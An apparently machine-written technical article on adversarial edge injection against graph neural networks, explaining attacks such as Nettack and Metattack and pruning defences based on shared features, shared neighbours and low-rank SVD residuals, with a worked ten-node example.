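# Pruning suspicious edges from attacked graphs by neighbourhood overlap, low-rank residuals and embedding similarity

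## Edge injection and the idea of pruning

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. Social networks, payment records and citations between scientific papers are all graphs, and people often want to classify their nodes, for example to identify spammers' accounts or the topic of a paper. Models usually do this better when they use the edges as well as the nodes, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. An attacker can exploit this through edge injection, which means adding false edges, for example by befriending strangers or citing irrelevant papers. These edges can change how a model classifies a node without altering the node's own description. One family of defences uses pruning, which scores every edge for plausibility and deletes the least plausible ones before or while a model trains on the graph.

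### What a model does with an edge

The adjacency matrix A of a graph with n nodes is an n × n table with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The edges here are undirected, so A is symmetric. Each node also has a feature vector, and stacking these vectors gives a second matrix, X. In Cora, a citation graph widely used in this field, the 2,708 nodes are papers, the 5,429 edges are citations, and each paper's 1,433 features record which words of a fixed vocabulary it contains. The papers fall into seven classes. In the usual node classification task, the model gets the whole graph, all the features and a few of the labels (commonly 20 papers per class for Cora), and predicts the remaining labels.

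A much smaller graph will serve as a running example. It has ten nodes in two groups. Group A contains u, a1, a2, a3 and a4, and group B contains v, b1, b2, b3 and b4. Every node is connected to every other node in its group, which makes ten edges per group and twenty in all, and no edge crosses between the groups. The attacker then adds one edge, u–v. Now u and v have five neighbours each, and the other eight nodes still have four.

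A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, defined by this update rule:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

H⁽ˡ⁾ holds one vector for each node at layer l, starting from the features, H⁽⁰⁾ = X. Ã is A plus the identity, which gives every node an edge to itself so that it keeps some of its own information. D̃ is a diagonal matrix whose entry d̃ᵢ is the degree of node i (its number of neighbours) plus one for that extra edge. W⁽ˡ⁾ contains the learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. The matrices around Ã give each edge i–j the weight 1/√(d̃ᵢd̃ⱼ), so each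 layer replaces a node's vector with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, and then transforms the result. Kipf and Welling's classifier uses two such layers and turns the output into class probabilities.

In the ten-node graph, before the attack, u takes one fifth of its new vector from itself and one fifth from each of its four neighbours. The attack raises d̃ for u from 5 to 6. Each of the four honest neighbours now has weight 1/√30, about 0.18, and v has weight 1/6. Because v contributes its entire feature vector, this one edge can change every entry of u's new vector. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, contrasted this with changing a feature. Changing one word in a paper's description alters only one dimension, and a node's neighbours soon dilute that change if there are many of them. The second layer spreads the damage further, since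 features from b1 to b4 now reach u through v, and u passes some of v's features on to a1 to a4.

The same arithmetic may explain why well-connected nodes are harder to attack. A false neighbour is one of six for u, but would be one of a hundred for a hub. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, found that poisoning attacks caused undefended models to misclassify only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets in three citation graphs.

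The harm a false neighbour does also depends on what the true neighbours are like. Homophily is the tendency of edges to join similar nodes, and heterophily is the tendency to join dissimilar ones. Citation graphs are homophilic, so a neighbour from another class is misleading evidence. In a heterophilic graph such neighbours are normal, so any filter that treats dissimilarity as a sign of tampering can wrongly flag true edges.

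### Who adds the edges, when, and how many

In random injection, the attacker picks the endpoints at random, without regard to the model or the defence. Some random baselines use class labels, however. RND, for example, links a target only to nodes of other classes. In targeted injection, the attacker chooses the edges that do the most harm, either to one node or to classification across the whole graph. In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes, chooses their features and connects them to existing nodes, much as a spammer opens new accounts.

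Researchers do not use these terms consistently. In *DeepRobust* (2020), the manual for a software library of attacks and defences, Li, Xu and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that forces a particular wrong label, but the library's graph package uses the same word for attacks on single nodes. Ngo and colleagues call one of their baselines a random attack, but it picks nodes by degree and features, so it is not random injection as defined above.

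*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, one of two targeted attacks that recur throughout the literature. Nettack attacks one node at a time, by changing either that node's own edges and features or those of a few nearby nodes that the attacker controls. At each step it evaluates the permitted changes on a simplified GCN and keeps the one that most favours a wrong class, until the budget runs out.

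*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which lowers accuracy across the whole graph. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, computes how changing each entry would affect the loss after training, flips the most damaging entry, and then repeats the process.

An attack does much more damage when it chooses its edges well. In the Nettack experiments on Cora, a GCN classified 90% of the target nodes correctly on the clean graph, 61% after RND had added its edges and 1% after Nettack, which could also alter features. The gap is smaller for attacks on a whole graph. With changes equal to 5% of the edges of Cora-ML (a variant of Cora), Metattack raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. DICE, a random baseline that connects nodes of different classes and cuts edges within a class, raised it to 18.0%,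 although it had the true label of every node and Metattack had a tenth of them.

The timing of an attack matters as well. Poisoning means changing the graph before the model is trained, and evasion means changing it afterwards. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write poisoning as a nested problem:

$$\max_{A'}\; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X),\,y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\; \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A',X),\,y\big)$$

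The attacker looks for a changed matrix A′ that maximises the attack loss ℓ_attack of a model f, given the true labels y, when the model's parameters θ* are trained on A′. In evasion, θ* is trained on the clean graph and stays fixed, so only the outer problem of maximising the loss over A′ remains.

That makes evasion easier to optimise, but not necessarily more harmful. Ngo and colleagues limited Nettack to one change per target. Across three homophilic graphs and four undefended models, the average misclassification rate was 27.8% under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning.

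Zügner and Günnemann trained a GCN on a clean graph and then ran it on a version in which Metattack had changed a quarter of the edges. Accuracy hardly fell. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph did badly even when run on the clean one. The harm was therefore in the learned weights, so cleaning the graph after training would come too late against this kind of poisoning.

The budget, Δ, is the number of edges the attacker may change. This limit is written ‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ, where the left side counts the changed entries of the matrix and the 2 is there because each edge occupies two entries. For attacks on the whole graph, researchers usually state the budget as a share of all edges. For attacks on one node, they base it on that node's degree. The Nettack experiments allowed the degree plus two, enough to outnumber the true neighbours. Ngo and colleagues tried one to five changes. With one change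 under evasion, Nettack fooled a GCN on about 30% of Cora targets, far below the near-total success above, though the two studies also differ in how they chose targets and tuned the models. In the ten-node graph, the edge u–v equals 5% of the edge count, or 25% of u's original degree.

### Why attackers mostly add

An attacker could also delete edges, and Metattack does when that pays. Zügner and Günnemann broke down its changes to Cora-ML by type:

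| Change | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edge deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About four in five changes added edges, mostly between nodes of different classes. Wu and colleagues noticed the same pattern in every attack they examined. In one case, Nettack removed the edge between a paper and one of its three neighbours, which had some of the same words, and added edges to two papers that had none of them.

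Attackers favour adding edges partly because there are far more edges to add than to delete. Nodes in Cora have four neighbours on average, so an attacker who can only delete soon runs out of edges to remove, and Metattack's rules also forbid cutting a node off entirely. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes but only 5,429 edges, which leaves some 670 possible additions for every possible deletion. Adding edges is also more flexible, because the attacker can choose which evidence to introduce, while deleting an edge can only remove support for the right class.

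This helps the defender, because a filter that only deletes edges cannot restore those an attacker has removed. About a fifth of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML are deletions, which such a filter cannot undo.

### Score, threshold, delete, train

The defences share a common form:

1. Give every edge i–j a score s(i, j) that is high when the edge looks natural.
2. Choose a threshold τ.
3. Delete every edge with s(i, j) < τ, by setting its two entries in A to 0.
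4. Train the GNN on what is left.

Pruning methods differ mainly in the score, which may measure how much an edge's endpoints have in common, how well a low-rank approximation of the graph reconstructs the edge, or how similar the endpoints' learned vectors are. The threshold is hard to choose for any of these scores because the defender normally has no sample of injected edges to tune it on and does not know how many edges the attacker can inject.

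A defence can also keep a suspicious edge and reduce its weight in the sum instead of deleting it. Wu and colleagues tried this first, letting a GCN learn its edge weights during training. They tested it on one node that an ordinary GCN misclassified with a confidence of 0.998 after a Nettack attack. The new model classified the node correctly, with a confidence of 0.912, and gave low weights to most of the edges between dissimilar papers. They then switched to deleting such edges before training, arguing that learned weights add parameters and may reduce scalability and accuracy.

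Down-weighting an adversarial edge still lets through a little information from the node the attacker connected, while deleting a true edge by mistake loses all the information it carried. Some defences combine the two approaches. GNNGuard, a GNN with a built-in defence, compares the endpoints' vectors at each layer and can reduce an edge's weight to zero. Mujkanovic and colleagues class it with the methods that reweight edges rather than with those that clean the graph beforehand.

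### Recall, precision and accuracy

A filter's recall is the share of injected edges that it deletes, and its precision is the share of deleted edges that were injected. Suppose a graph has 1,000 true edges and 50 injected ones, and a filter deletes 200 edges, 45 of them injected. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 22.5% because the other 155 deleted edges were true.

Many evaluations report neither figure, only the model's accuracy after pruning. Accuracy cannot replace these figures, because a GNN can still use the node features when edges are removed. If a filter deletes every edge, Ã becomes the identity matrix and the GCN becomes an ordinary neural network that classifies each node by its own features. On Citeseer, another citation graph, Metattack needed to change only 5% of the edges to push a GCN below a baseline that ignores the graph. Deleting every edge from that attacked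 graph, including the true ones, would probably raise accuracy.

Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard pruned all 36,101 edges of Chameleon, a heterophilic graph, and that every attack then had a misclassification rate of zero. The benchmark picks targets that the model classifies correctly and counts how many the attack flips, and an edge attack has nothing to act on when no edges are left. As a filter, GNNGuard had perfect recall, but its precision against a single injected edge would have been about 0.003%.

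Accuracy can also be misleading in the other direction. It may stay high even when a filter misses most of the injected edges, because those edges did little harm. This is a real possibility with random injection.

### Whether injected edges are different by nature

Every filter of this kind relies on injected edges looking different from true ones. In the early attacks they often did, at least in their endpoints' features, but researchers disagree about why.

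Wu and colleagues argue that the difference results from how the attack works. A GCN sums over a node's neighbours, so an attacker misleads it by adding neighbours from another class, which in a homophilic graph tend to have different features. Their filter helped against all four attacks they tried, so they concluded that the attacks target similar kinds of edges and that the defence is, to some degree, "attack-independent".

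Mujkanovic and colleagues object that many defences were developed by studying the edges of a single attack, often Nettack, and that an attacker can restrict the search to edges that pass the filter. The objection has some force because Nettack was designed to hide its changes only by keeping the graph's degree distribution and the co-occurrence of features close to the original. It did not check whether the endpoints of a new edge resembled each other, which Wu and colleagues later tested. Agreement among four attacks that were not designed to evade the filter is weak evidence about an attack that takes it into account.

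Metattack's edges don't fit either account well. Zügner and Günnemann compared them with the true edges of Cora-ML by the distance between the endpoints before the attack, the number of shortest paths that use the edge, and the endpoints' degrees. They found "no clear distinction", only a slight tendency for Metattack to join distant nodes of low degree. These measures are all structural, so the result doesn't show whether the endpoints' features would distinguish the edges. Joining nodes of different classes doesn't explain the damage by itself, since DICE also does this and does much less damage.

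An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would settle the question. Wu and colleagues are right if the edges that pass the filter are mostly harmless. But a typical paper in Cora has about 2,700 others that it does not link to, and an attacker with a budget of five edges needs only five of those possible links to be both plausible and harmful.

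## Neighbourhood overlap as a test for injected edges

Some theory supports the claim that an edge has to look implausible to do harm. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, proved a version of it for a simplified two-layer GNN with no nonlinear step. In their model, each node's features combine a marker of its class with a constant background, and the nodes around the target all have the same degree. If the graph is homophilic, a single change raises the attack loss for the target only when it makes the graph more heterophilic. The attacker therefore has to add an edge between nodes of different classes or remove one between nodes of the same class. Changing the target's own edges also does more harm than changing edges further away.

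In a homophilic graph, the second layer reinforces the effect of the first, because most of the new neighbour's own neighbours share its class and it passes their features on to the target.

Zhu and colleagues then ran Nettack on three real citation graphs, with a budget of one change per target. 150 changes worked on Cora, 153 on Pubmed and 121 on Citeseer. All 424 made the graph more heterophilic, and all but one added an edge. But Zhu and colleagues also point out that many edges between classes do no harm.

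A defender can't use this result directly because it concerns class labels, which the model is supposed to predict. The defender needs a substitute that is observable for every node, and the obvious candidates are the features and neighbours that the endpoints share. In the theorem's model, features are a perfect substitute by construction, since all nodes of a class have the same ones. Real features vary within a class, but the pattern still seems to hold. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) compared the edges that Metattack added to Cora and Citeseer, at a budget of 5%, with the edges it left unchanged. Most of the added edges joined nodes with very dissimilar features.

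### Shared features and GCN-Jaccard

The feature Jaccard score is the number of binary features two nodes share, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

$$J_{\text{feat}}(i,j)=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{11}+M_{10}+M_{01}}$$

M₁₁ counts the features that both nodes have, M₁₀ those that only i has, and M₀₁ those that only j has. Two papers with 20 vocabulary words each, five of them in common, score 5/35, or about 0.14. The formula leaves out words that neither paper contains, because they would dominate the score. In Cora, 1,398 words would be absent from both of these papers, and counting those as agreement would raise the score to 0.98. The score would still be 0.97 if the papers had no words in common.

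True neighbours can also have scores only slightly above 0. In the example from Wu and colleagues, Nettack removed an edge between two papers that they describe as similar, but whose score was 0.113.

The filter later named GCN-Jaccard first computes the feature Jaccard score of every edge in the attacked graph. It then deletes the edges with low scores, which in the original experiments meant a score of exactly 0. Finally, an ordinary GCN trains on the remaining edges and all the features.

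The filter passes over the edges once, so its running time is proportional to the number of edges. Wu and colleagues' unoptimised code added 7.52 seconds to training on Cora-ML and 3.79 seconds on Citeseer. The formula needs binary features. For continuous features, *Are All Edges Necessary?* (Gu, Li and Chen, 2022) uses the cosine similarity of the two nodes' feature vectors instead.

Deletion can leave a node with no neighbours, which protects it from false edges but also removes whatever its true neighbours could have contributed. To prevent this, the implementation in GreatX, a software library that includes graph defences, by default keeps the edge into a node that has only one neighbour. But it counts neighbours before deleting any edges, so a node with two neighbours loses both if both edges score 0.

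Gu and colleagues propose a stricter safeguard, which keeps enough edges for the whole graph to stay connected. This could preserve false edges as well. In the ten-node graph, the false edge u–v is the only connection between the two groups, so the safeguard would have to keep it.

### The 2019 experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on Cora-ML and Citeseer. They used 20% of the nodes as labelled data, half for training and half for validation. In each graph they chose 40 target nodes: the ten with the highest prediction scores, the ten with the lowest, and twenty drawn at random from the rest. After each attack they retrained the GCN on the changed graph, once with the filter and once without.

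Besides Nettack, Wu and colleagues used three gradient-based attacks. FGSM and JSMA come from work on image classifiers. IG-JSMA is their own refinement, which adds up gradients along a path between two graphs. They did this because an ordinary gradient poorly predicts the effect of changing an edge from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of the 40 targets that the GCN classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML, no filter | Cora-ML, filter | Citeseer, no filter | Citeseer, filter |
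|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| JSMA | 0 | 0.775 | 0.050 | 0.775 |
| Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.800 |

Under Nettack, the filter raised the number of correctly classified targets from one to 24 on Cora-ML and from one to 31 on Citeseer. On clean graphs, it barely changed average accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Wu and colleagues excluded runs with unusually low accuracy (75% or less on Cora-ML, 65% or less on Citeseer) from these averages because the results varied so much.

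The filter undid only part of the damage. The classification margin is the probability a model assigns to the true class minus the highest probability it assigns to any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. For the Cora-ML targets, the average margin was 0.693 on the clean graph, fell to −0.839 after Nettack, and recovered only to 0.242 with the filter. Each target accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between the attacks mean little.

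None of the four attacks took the filter into account, although an edge could escape deletion if its two papers shared a single word. Attacks designed to evade the filter came later. Wu and colleagues don't report how many edges they deleted, so the experiment gives neither recall nor precision. It does show that the attacks of the time relied heavily on edges between papers with no words in common.

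GCN-Jaccard remains a standard baseline, and *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still lists it among the main methods for cleaning a graph before training. Wu and colleagues claimed that its defence was to some degree independent of the attack used, but later opinions have been less favourable. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) describes methods of this kind as "unable to defend against multiple types of adversarial attacks".

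The later experiments in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* suggest that both descriptions are overstated. Over all of Cora's test nodes, a GCN scored 83.1% on the clean graph. When Metattack changed 25% of the edges, accuracy fell to 38.4% without the filter and 64.6% with it. The filter helped much less against Topology attack, which treats the choice of edges as a continuous optimisation problem. At a budget of 5%, a GCN scored 71.8% without the filter and 73.1% with it, so pruning recovered about one of the eleven points lost. At 25%, the filter raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.9%. The exact values call for some caution because some rows for other defences repeat the same numbers under different datasets, which looks like a copying error.

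### Shared neighbours and triangles

The neighbourhood Jaccard score applies the same idea to the graph itself. It is the number of neighbours two nodes share, divided by the number of distinct neighbours they have between them:

$$J_{\text{nbr}}(i,j)=\frac{|N(i)\cap N(j)|}{|N(i)\cup N(j)|}$$

N(i) is the set of i's neighbours. The neighbourhood score depends only on edges, including any the attacker has added. False edges don't affect the feature score, which depends only on the nodes' descriptions.

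Neighbourhood overlap has the advantage of working on graphs without features. Polblogs, a graph of links between political blogs, is a standard example. To run their attacks on it, Wu and colleagues gave each blog a unique feature so that a GCN had input features. No two blogs then share a feature, so GCN-Jaccard would delete every edge. They tested the filter only on their other two graphs, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* likewise reports no GCN-Jaccard results for Polblogs.

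If an edge joins i and j, each neighbour they share forms a triangle with them, so the numerator counts the triangles that contain the edge. A score of 0 means that the edge belongs to no triangle, and that without it i and j would be at least three steps apart. An edge can never score 1, because i and j are each other's neighbours but not their own, so both are in the union and neither is in the intersection. An edge whose endpoints share n neighbours therefore scores at most n/(n + 2).

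Link prediction, the task of guessing which unconnected nodes will connect, gives a reason to expect triangles around true edges. *Crypto'Graph* (Azogagh, Birba and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Newman's work on scientific collaboration, which found that two physicists are more likely to write a paper together the more co-authors they have in common. A pruning filter scores existing edges the same way a link predictor scores missing ones, but it removes the edges with low scores instead of proposing those with high scores.

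Link predictors often use the plain count of common neighbours, which favours nodes with many neighbours. Two hubs with 100 neighbours each can easily have three in common by chance. Their Jaccard score would be 3/197, or about 0.015, while two nodes with four neighbours each and three in common would score 0.6.

In the ten-node graph, every edge scores 0.6 before the attack. For example, a1 and a2 share u, a3 and a4, and have five distinct neighbours between them. After the attacker adds u–v, the scores are as follows:

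| Edge | Common neighbours | Distinct neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| u–v (injected) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| u–a1, and the other seven true edges at u or v | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| a1–a2, and the other eleven true edges | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.5 separates the false edge from the true ones. The attack has also lowered the scores of eight true edges, since v now counts as one of u's neighbours and u as one of v's. *Robust Node Affinities via Jaccard-Biased Random Walks and Rank Aggregation* (2026) describes a more general form of this problem, in which randomly adding and removing edges makes the overlap in the observed graph a biased estimate of the overlap in the original.

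The right threshold depends on how overlap is defined. In *A quantum annealing approach to graph node embedding* (2025), each node counts as a member of its own neighbourhood, so that adjacent nodes never score 0. Under that definition, u–v scores 0.2, u–a1 scores 0.83 and a1–a2 scores 1. The edges keep the same order, but a filter that deletes only edges with a score of 0 would delete nothing.

Some evidence suggests that real attacks lower a graph's clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of the same node are also neighbours of each other. In the experiments in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Topology attack added 1,269 edges to Cora and removed none, and the coefficient fell from 0.238 to 0.174. The new edges must have closed few triangles relative to the number of neighbours they created. Metattack lowered the coefficient to 0.194 at the same budget,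 although some of that fall could come from the edges it deleted.

However, an average over the graph doesn't show that individual injected edges are easy to find. Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack tends only slightly to connect distant nodes, which is a reason for doubt because a neighbourhood score of 0 indicates that the endpoints are distant.

### Pruning by shared neighbours in practice

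Azogagh and colleagues apply neighbourhood scores directly to graph poisoning. They consider two organisations that know the same nodes but hold different edges, such as two companies with records of different dealings between the same customers. Their cryptographic protocol counts common neighbours in the combined graph without revealing either party's edges. It can also calculate the Jaccard score with no extra overhead. Each party then removes the edges it considers unlikely and trains a GNN on the rest.

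In experiments on one real dataset, cooperation between parties almost always helped, even when only one party's data had been poisoned. How much it helped depended on how much the parties already had in common, the number of false edges and the attack. Pooling edges probably helps because a party with half the edges misses many common neighbours, so its true edges can look as unsupported as false ones.

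*EdgeRefine* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the neighbourhood score to remove false edges introduced for privacy rather than by an attacker. The graph's owner hides its connections by randomly flipping entries of the adjacency matrix before sending it to a server. The server sorts all pairs of nodes into bins by Jaccard score and estimates how likely a pair in each bin is to be connected. It then builds a new graph mainly from the highest-ranked edges it received, plus some high-ranked pairs that were not connected in the received graph.

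The privacy noise adds far more false edges than any attack considered so far. At one of Ding and colleagues' privacy settings (ε = 2.5), an unconnected pair of nodes has about a 7.6% chance of becoming a false edge. On Cora, this produces some 278,000 false edges, compared with roughly 4,900 surviving true ones. They report that a GCN trained on the cleaned graph was 19.7% more accurate at this setting than competing privacy methods.

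This is weaker evidence for the Jaccard score than it seems. By default, the method keeps only 1% as many edges as the original graph had, which for Cora is about 52 edges among 2,708 papers. A GCN on such a sparse graph classifies almost every paper from its own words alone. High accuracy could therefore come from discarding nearly all the edges, whether or not the score picked out the true ones.

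### What the scores assume

Both scores assume homophily. The neighbourhood score also requires that the true edges form enough triangles and that the injected edges are spread thinly. The feature score requires features that the attacker has not been able to tailor.

The test depends on homophily because, without it, a harmful edge need not join different kinds of node. Zhu and colleagues found that in heterophilic graphs, a new neighbour of the target's own class can do harm if both nodes have enough neighbours, because it passes on features from its own neighbours, many of which belong to other classes. They ran Nettack on FB100, a graph with two classes in which 53% of edges join nodes of the same class. Half of the effective edges joined nodes with the same true label. All of the effective edges joined nodes that a GCN had assigned to different classes, but this describes the model's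 predictions rather than what the nodes have in common.

The neighbourhood score also needs triangles, and a homophilic graph can have very few of them. A graph that links customers only to products has none. A customer's neighbours are all products and a product's neighbours are all customers, so every edge scores 0. In any graph, an edge to a node with no other neighbours scores 0 too, because it can't be part of a triangle. A filter that deletes every edge with a neighbourhood score of 0 would cut off all of these nodes, including honest newcomers to a social network. The feature score doesn't have this problem on sparse graphs.

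The test is vulnerable to attackers who can change node features. If two papers have 20 words each and nothing in common, replacing one word in one of them with a word from the other raises their score from 0 to 1/39, or about 0.026, which is enough to keep an edge between them under the rule Wu and colleagues used. Nettack and node injection both give the attacker some control over features. How much this matters depends on the application, since an attacker can rewrite the profile of an account it controls but would have trouble changing the text of a published paper.

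### Injected edges that support each other

The edge u–v had a neighbourhood score of 0 because the attacker added no other edges. Suppose the attacker instead joins u to v, b1 and b2, three nodes of group B that are already neighbours of each other. Then u and v share b1 and b2 and have ten distinct neighbours between them, so u–v scores 2/10, or 0.2. The edges u–b1 and u–b2 also score 0.2, because each injected edge gains its common neighbours from the other two. A filter that deletes only edges with a score of 0 would miss all three.

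Meanwhile, u's true edges lose ground because its growing list of neighbours enlarges the union. With k injected edges from u to group B, each of them scores (k − 1)/10, and each of u's true edges scores 3/(5 + k):

| Injected edges at u | Score of each injected edge | Score of each true edge at u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

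With three injected edges, a threshold of 0.3 would still separate the false edges from the true ones. With five, the false edges score higher than u's true edges, so any threshold that removes the false edges also removes the true ones. Node u is then connected to all of its own group and all of group B, and the edges alone don't show which connections came first. Five additions to u would be within the budget of the original Nettack experiments.

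The effect depends on where the edges go as well as their number. If the attacker had placed the same three edges at u–v, a1–b1 and a2–b2, no two would have shared an endpoint and all three would have scored 0. The false neighbours must also be connected to each other. This is easy in a group where everyone is connected, but in a sparse graph like Cora, an attacker who chose targets without considering overlap would rarely pick two adjacent ones. Neither placement affects the feature score, because new edges don't change the endpoints' features.

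Attacks on a single node tend to concentrate their edges. In *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), one of the main attack types puts every false edge directly on the target, up to the number of neighbours the target already has. *EDoG* describes a similar limit for the trained link predictor in its detector. A single false edge hardly affects what the predictor learns, so the edge still looks unlikely, but many false edges make the predictor less accurate because it learns from them too.

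They also found that a large cluster of false edges can be detected in other ways. By looking for outliers instead of unlikely links, they achieved an AUC above 0.9 for targets with more than ten neighbours. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen false edge as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. An attacker who adds enough edges to create overlap may therefore become easier to detect by another test.

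An attacker on a social network may create neighbourhood overlap without trying to evade a filter. Gu and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which 102 automated accounts sent friend requests to random users. Almost 20% of users accepted a request from a complete stranger, but about 60% accepted when they had one friend in common with the account. An attacker who first gains a common friend can therefore add the next false edge more easily, and that edge will have a neighbourhood score above 0.

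## Low-rank residuals as a test for injected edges

Neighbourhood overlap scores an edge by the neighbours its two endpoints share, so a few well-placed false edges can raise each other's scores. A low-rank test compares each edge with patterns that run through the whole graph. Those patterns should be harder to alter for an attacker who can change only a few edges.

### The case for a few large patterns

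A few facts about group membership may account for much of a real graph. If everyone in a group of 100 people knows everyone else, a list of the members accounts for all 4,950 edges between them. Listing a hub and the 100 other nodes it connects to accounts for another 100 edges. A single false edge between two groups fits neither pattern.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows needed to build all the others. A hub adds at most two to the rank, and a fully connected group would add at most one if each member counted as its own neighbour. Because A has zeros on its diagonal, the exact rank of such a group equals its number of members, but a rank-one matrix still approximates its edges closely. The stochastic block model, a standard statistical model of communities, makes the probability of an edge depend only on the groups its endpoints belong to, so with k groups the matrix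 of probabilities has rank at most k. *Outliers Detection in Networks with Missing Links* (2019) uses a more general version, in which ordinary nodes follow any low-rank pattern and a few outlier nodes connect arbitrarily.

The low-rank test doesn't require homophily or triangles. If ten customers all buy the same twenty products, every edge in that graph has a neighbourhood score of 0, but a matrix of rank 2 reproduces all 200 edges exactly.

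Evidence from real graphs partly supports the low-rank assumption. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) examined many real networks and found that their singular values, which measure how much each pattern contributes to the matrix, usually fall off quickly. The stable rank, which is the sum of all the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared, is generally below 10% of the number of nodes. However, the exact rank is often close to the number of nodes. The ten-node graph before the attack is similar, with an exact rank of 10 and a stable rank of 2.5.

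A stable rank below 10% of the number of nodes is a loose condition. The main connected part of Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, so the condition would allow a stable rank of up to 281. At that limit, the ten largest singular values would account for at most 10/281, or about 3.6%, of the sum of squared singular values. The finding therefore supports describing a graph with far fewer patterns than nodes, but not necessarily with as few as ten.

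*Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced the Pro-GNN defence, reports that removing adversarial edges lowers a graph's rank much faster than removing normal edges.

### Truncation and residuals

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size. For a symmetric adjacency matrix it takes this form:

$$A=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda_k\,q_k q_k^{\top},\qquad \sigma_k=|\lambda_k|,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_n$$

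Each qₖ is a vector of length 1 with one entry per node, and different qₖ are perpendicular to each other. The singular value σₖ gives the size of the pattern, and λₖ is the same number with its sign. The truncated SVD keeps only the first r patterns, and the residual of an edge is what they fail to reproduce:

$$(A_r)_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\lambda_k\,q_k(i)\,q_k(j),\qquad R_{ij}=A_{ij}-(A_r)_{ij}$$

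No rank-r matrix approximates the adjacency matrix A with a smaller sum of squared residuals than Aᵣ. Each edge has a 1 in A, so its residual is 1 minus its value in Aᵣ. A filter deletes the edges with the largest residuals.

In the ten-node graph with the false edge u–v, the two largest singular values are 4.24 and 3.83. The first pattern has positive entries everywhere (0.372 at u and v, 0.301 at the other nodes) and describes how well connected each node is. The second separates the groups, with entries of 0.271 at u, 0.327 at the other four nodes in its group, and the corresponding negative values in group B. The rank-2 value of u–v is 4.24 × 0.372² − 3.83 × 0.271², or about 0.31, which leaves a residual of 0.69. For edges within a group, the second term is added instead of subtracted.

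The result depends heavily on the rank:

| Edge | Residual at rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u–v (injected) | 0.41 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| u–a1, and the other seven true edges at u or v | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| a1–a2, and the other eleven true edges | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

At rank 2, any threshold between 0.21 and 0.69 isolates the false edge u–v. At rank 1, the approximation does not separate the groups, and u–v fits better than any true edge because u and v have the most neighbours. At rank 3, the approximation reproduces u–v almost perfectly because the third pattern is mostly the attack, with 85% of its squared weight on u and v. A filter would then delete true edges such as a1–a2 first.

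A defender who knew that the graph had two groups would choose rank 2. On a real graph nobody knows the right rank, and the table shows how much being off by one can matter.

### Which edges survive truncation

Truncation amounts to multiplying A by the matrix P = Σ qₖqₖᵀ, where the sum covers the r patterns kept. Writing out one entry of the product shows where the value of an edge comes from:

$$(A_r)_{ij}=\sum_{k\in N(j)}P_{ik}=P_{ii}+\sum_{k\in N(j),\,k\ne i}P_{ik}$$

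The first term, Pᵢᵢ, is the edge's support for itself. It lies between 0 and 1 and is large when node i has a large weight in the leading patterns. The second term is the support from j's other neighbours, each weighted by how similar its position in those patterns is to i's. This resembles neighbourhood overlap, except that j's neighbours need only be the same kind of node as i, not neighbours of i.

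At rank 2, the edge u–v gets 0.21 from its own term and 0.02 from each of b1 to b4, for a total of 0.31. In the clean graph, the edge u–a1 gets 0.2 from each of a1's four neighbours, for a total of 0.8.

The Pᵢᵢ of all nodes add up to r, so their average is r/n, which is 0.004 at rank 10 in the main part of Cora-ML. An edge between two ordinary nodes, whether true or false, therefore adds very little to its own low-rank reconstruction and survives only if enough other edges follow the same pattern. True edges in a dense community meet this condition, but the test may remove a true edge between two small research fields.

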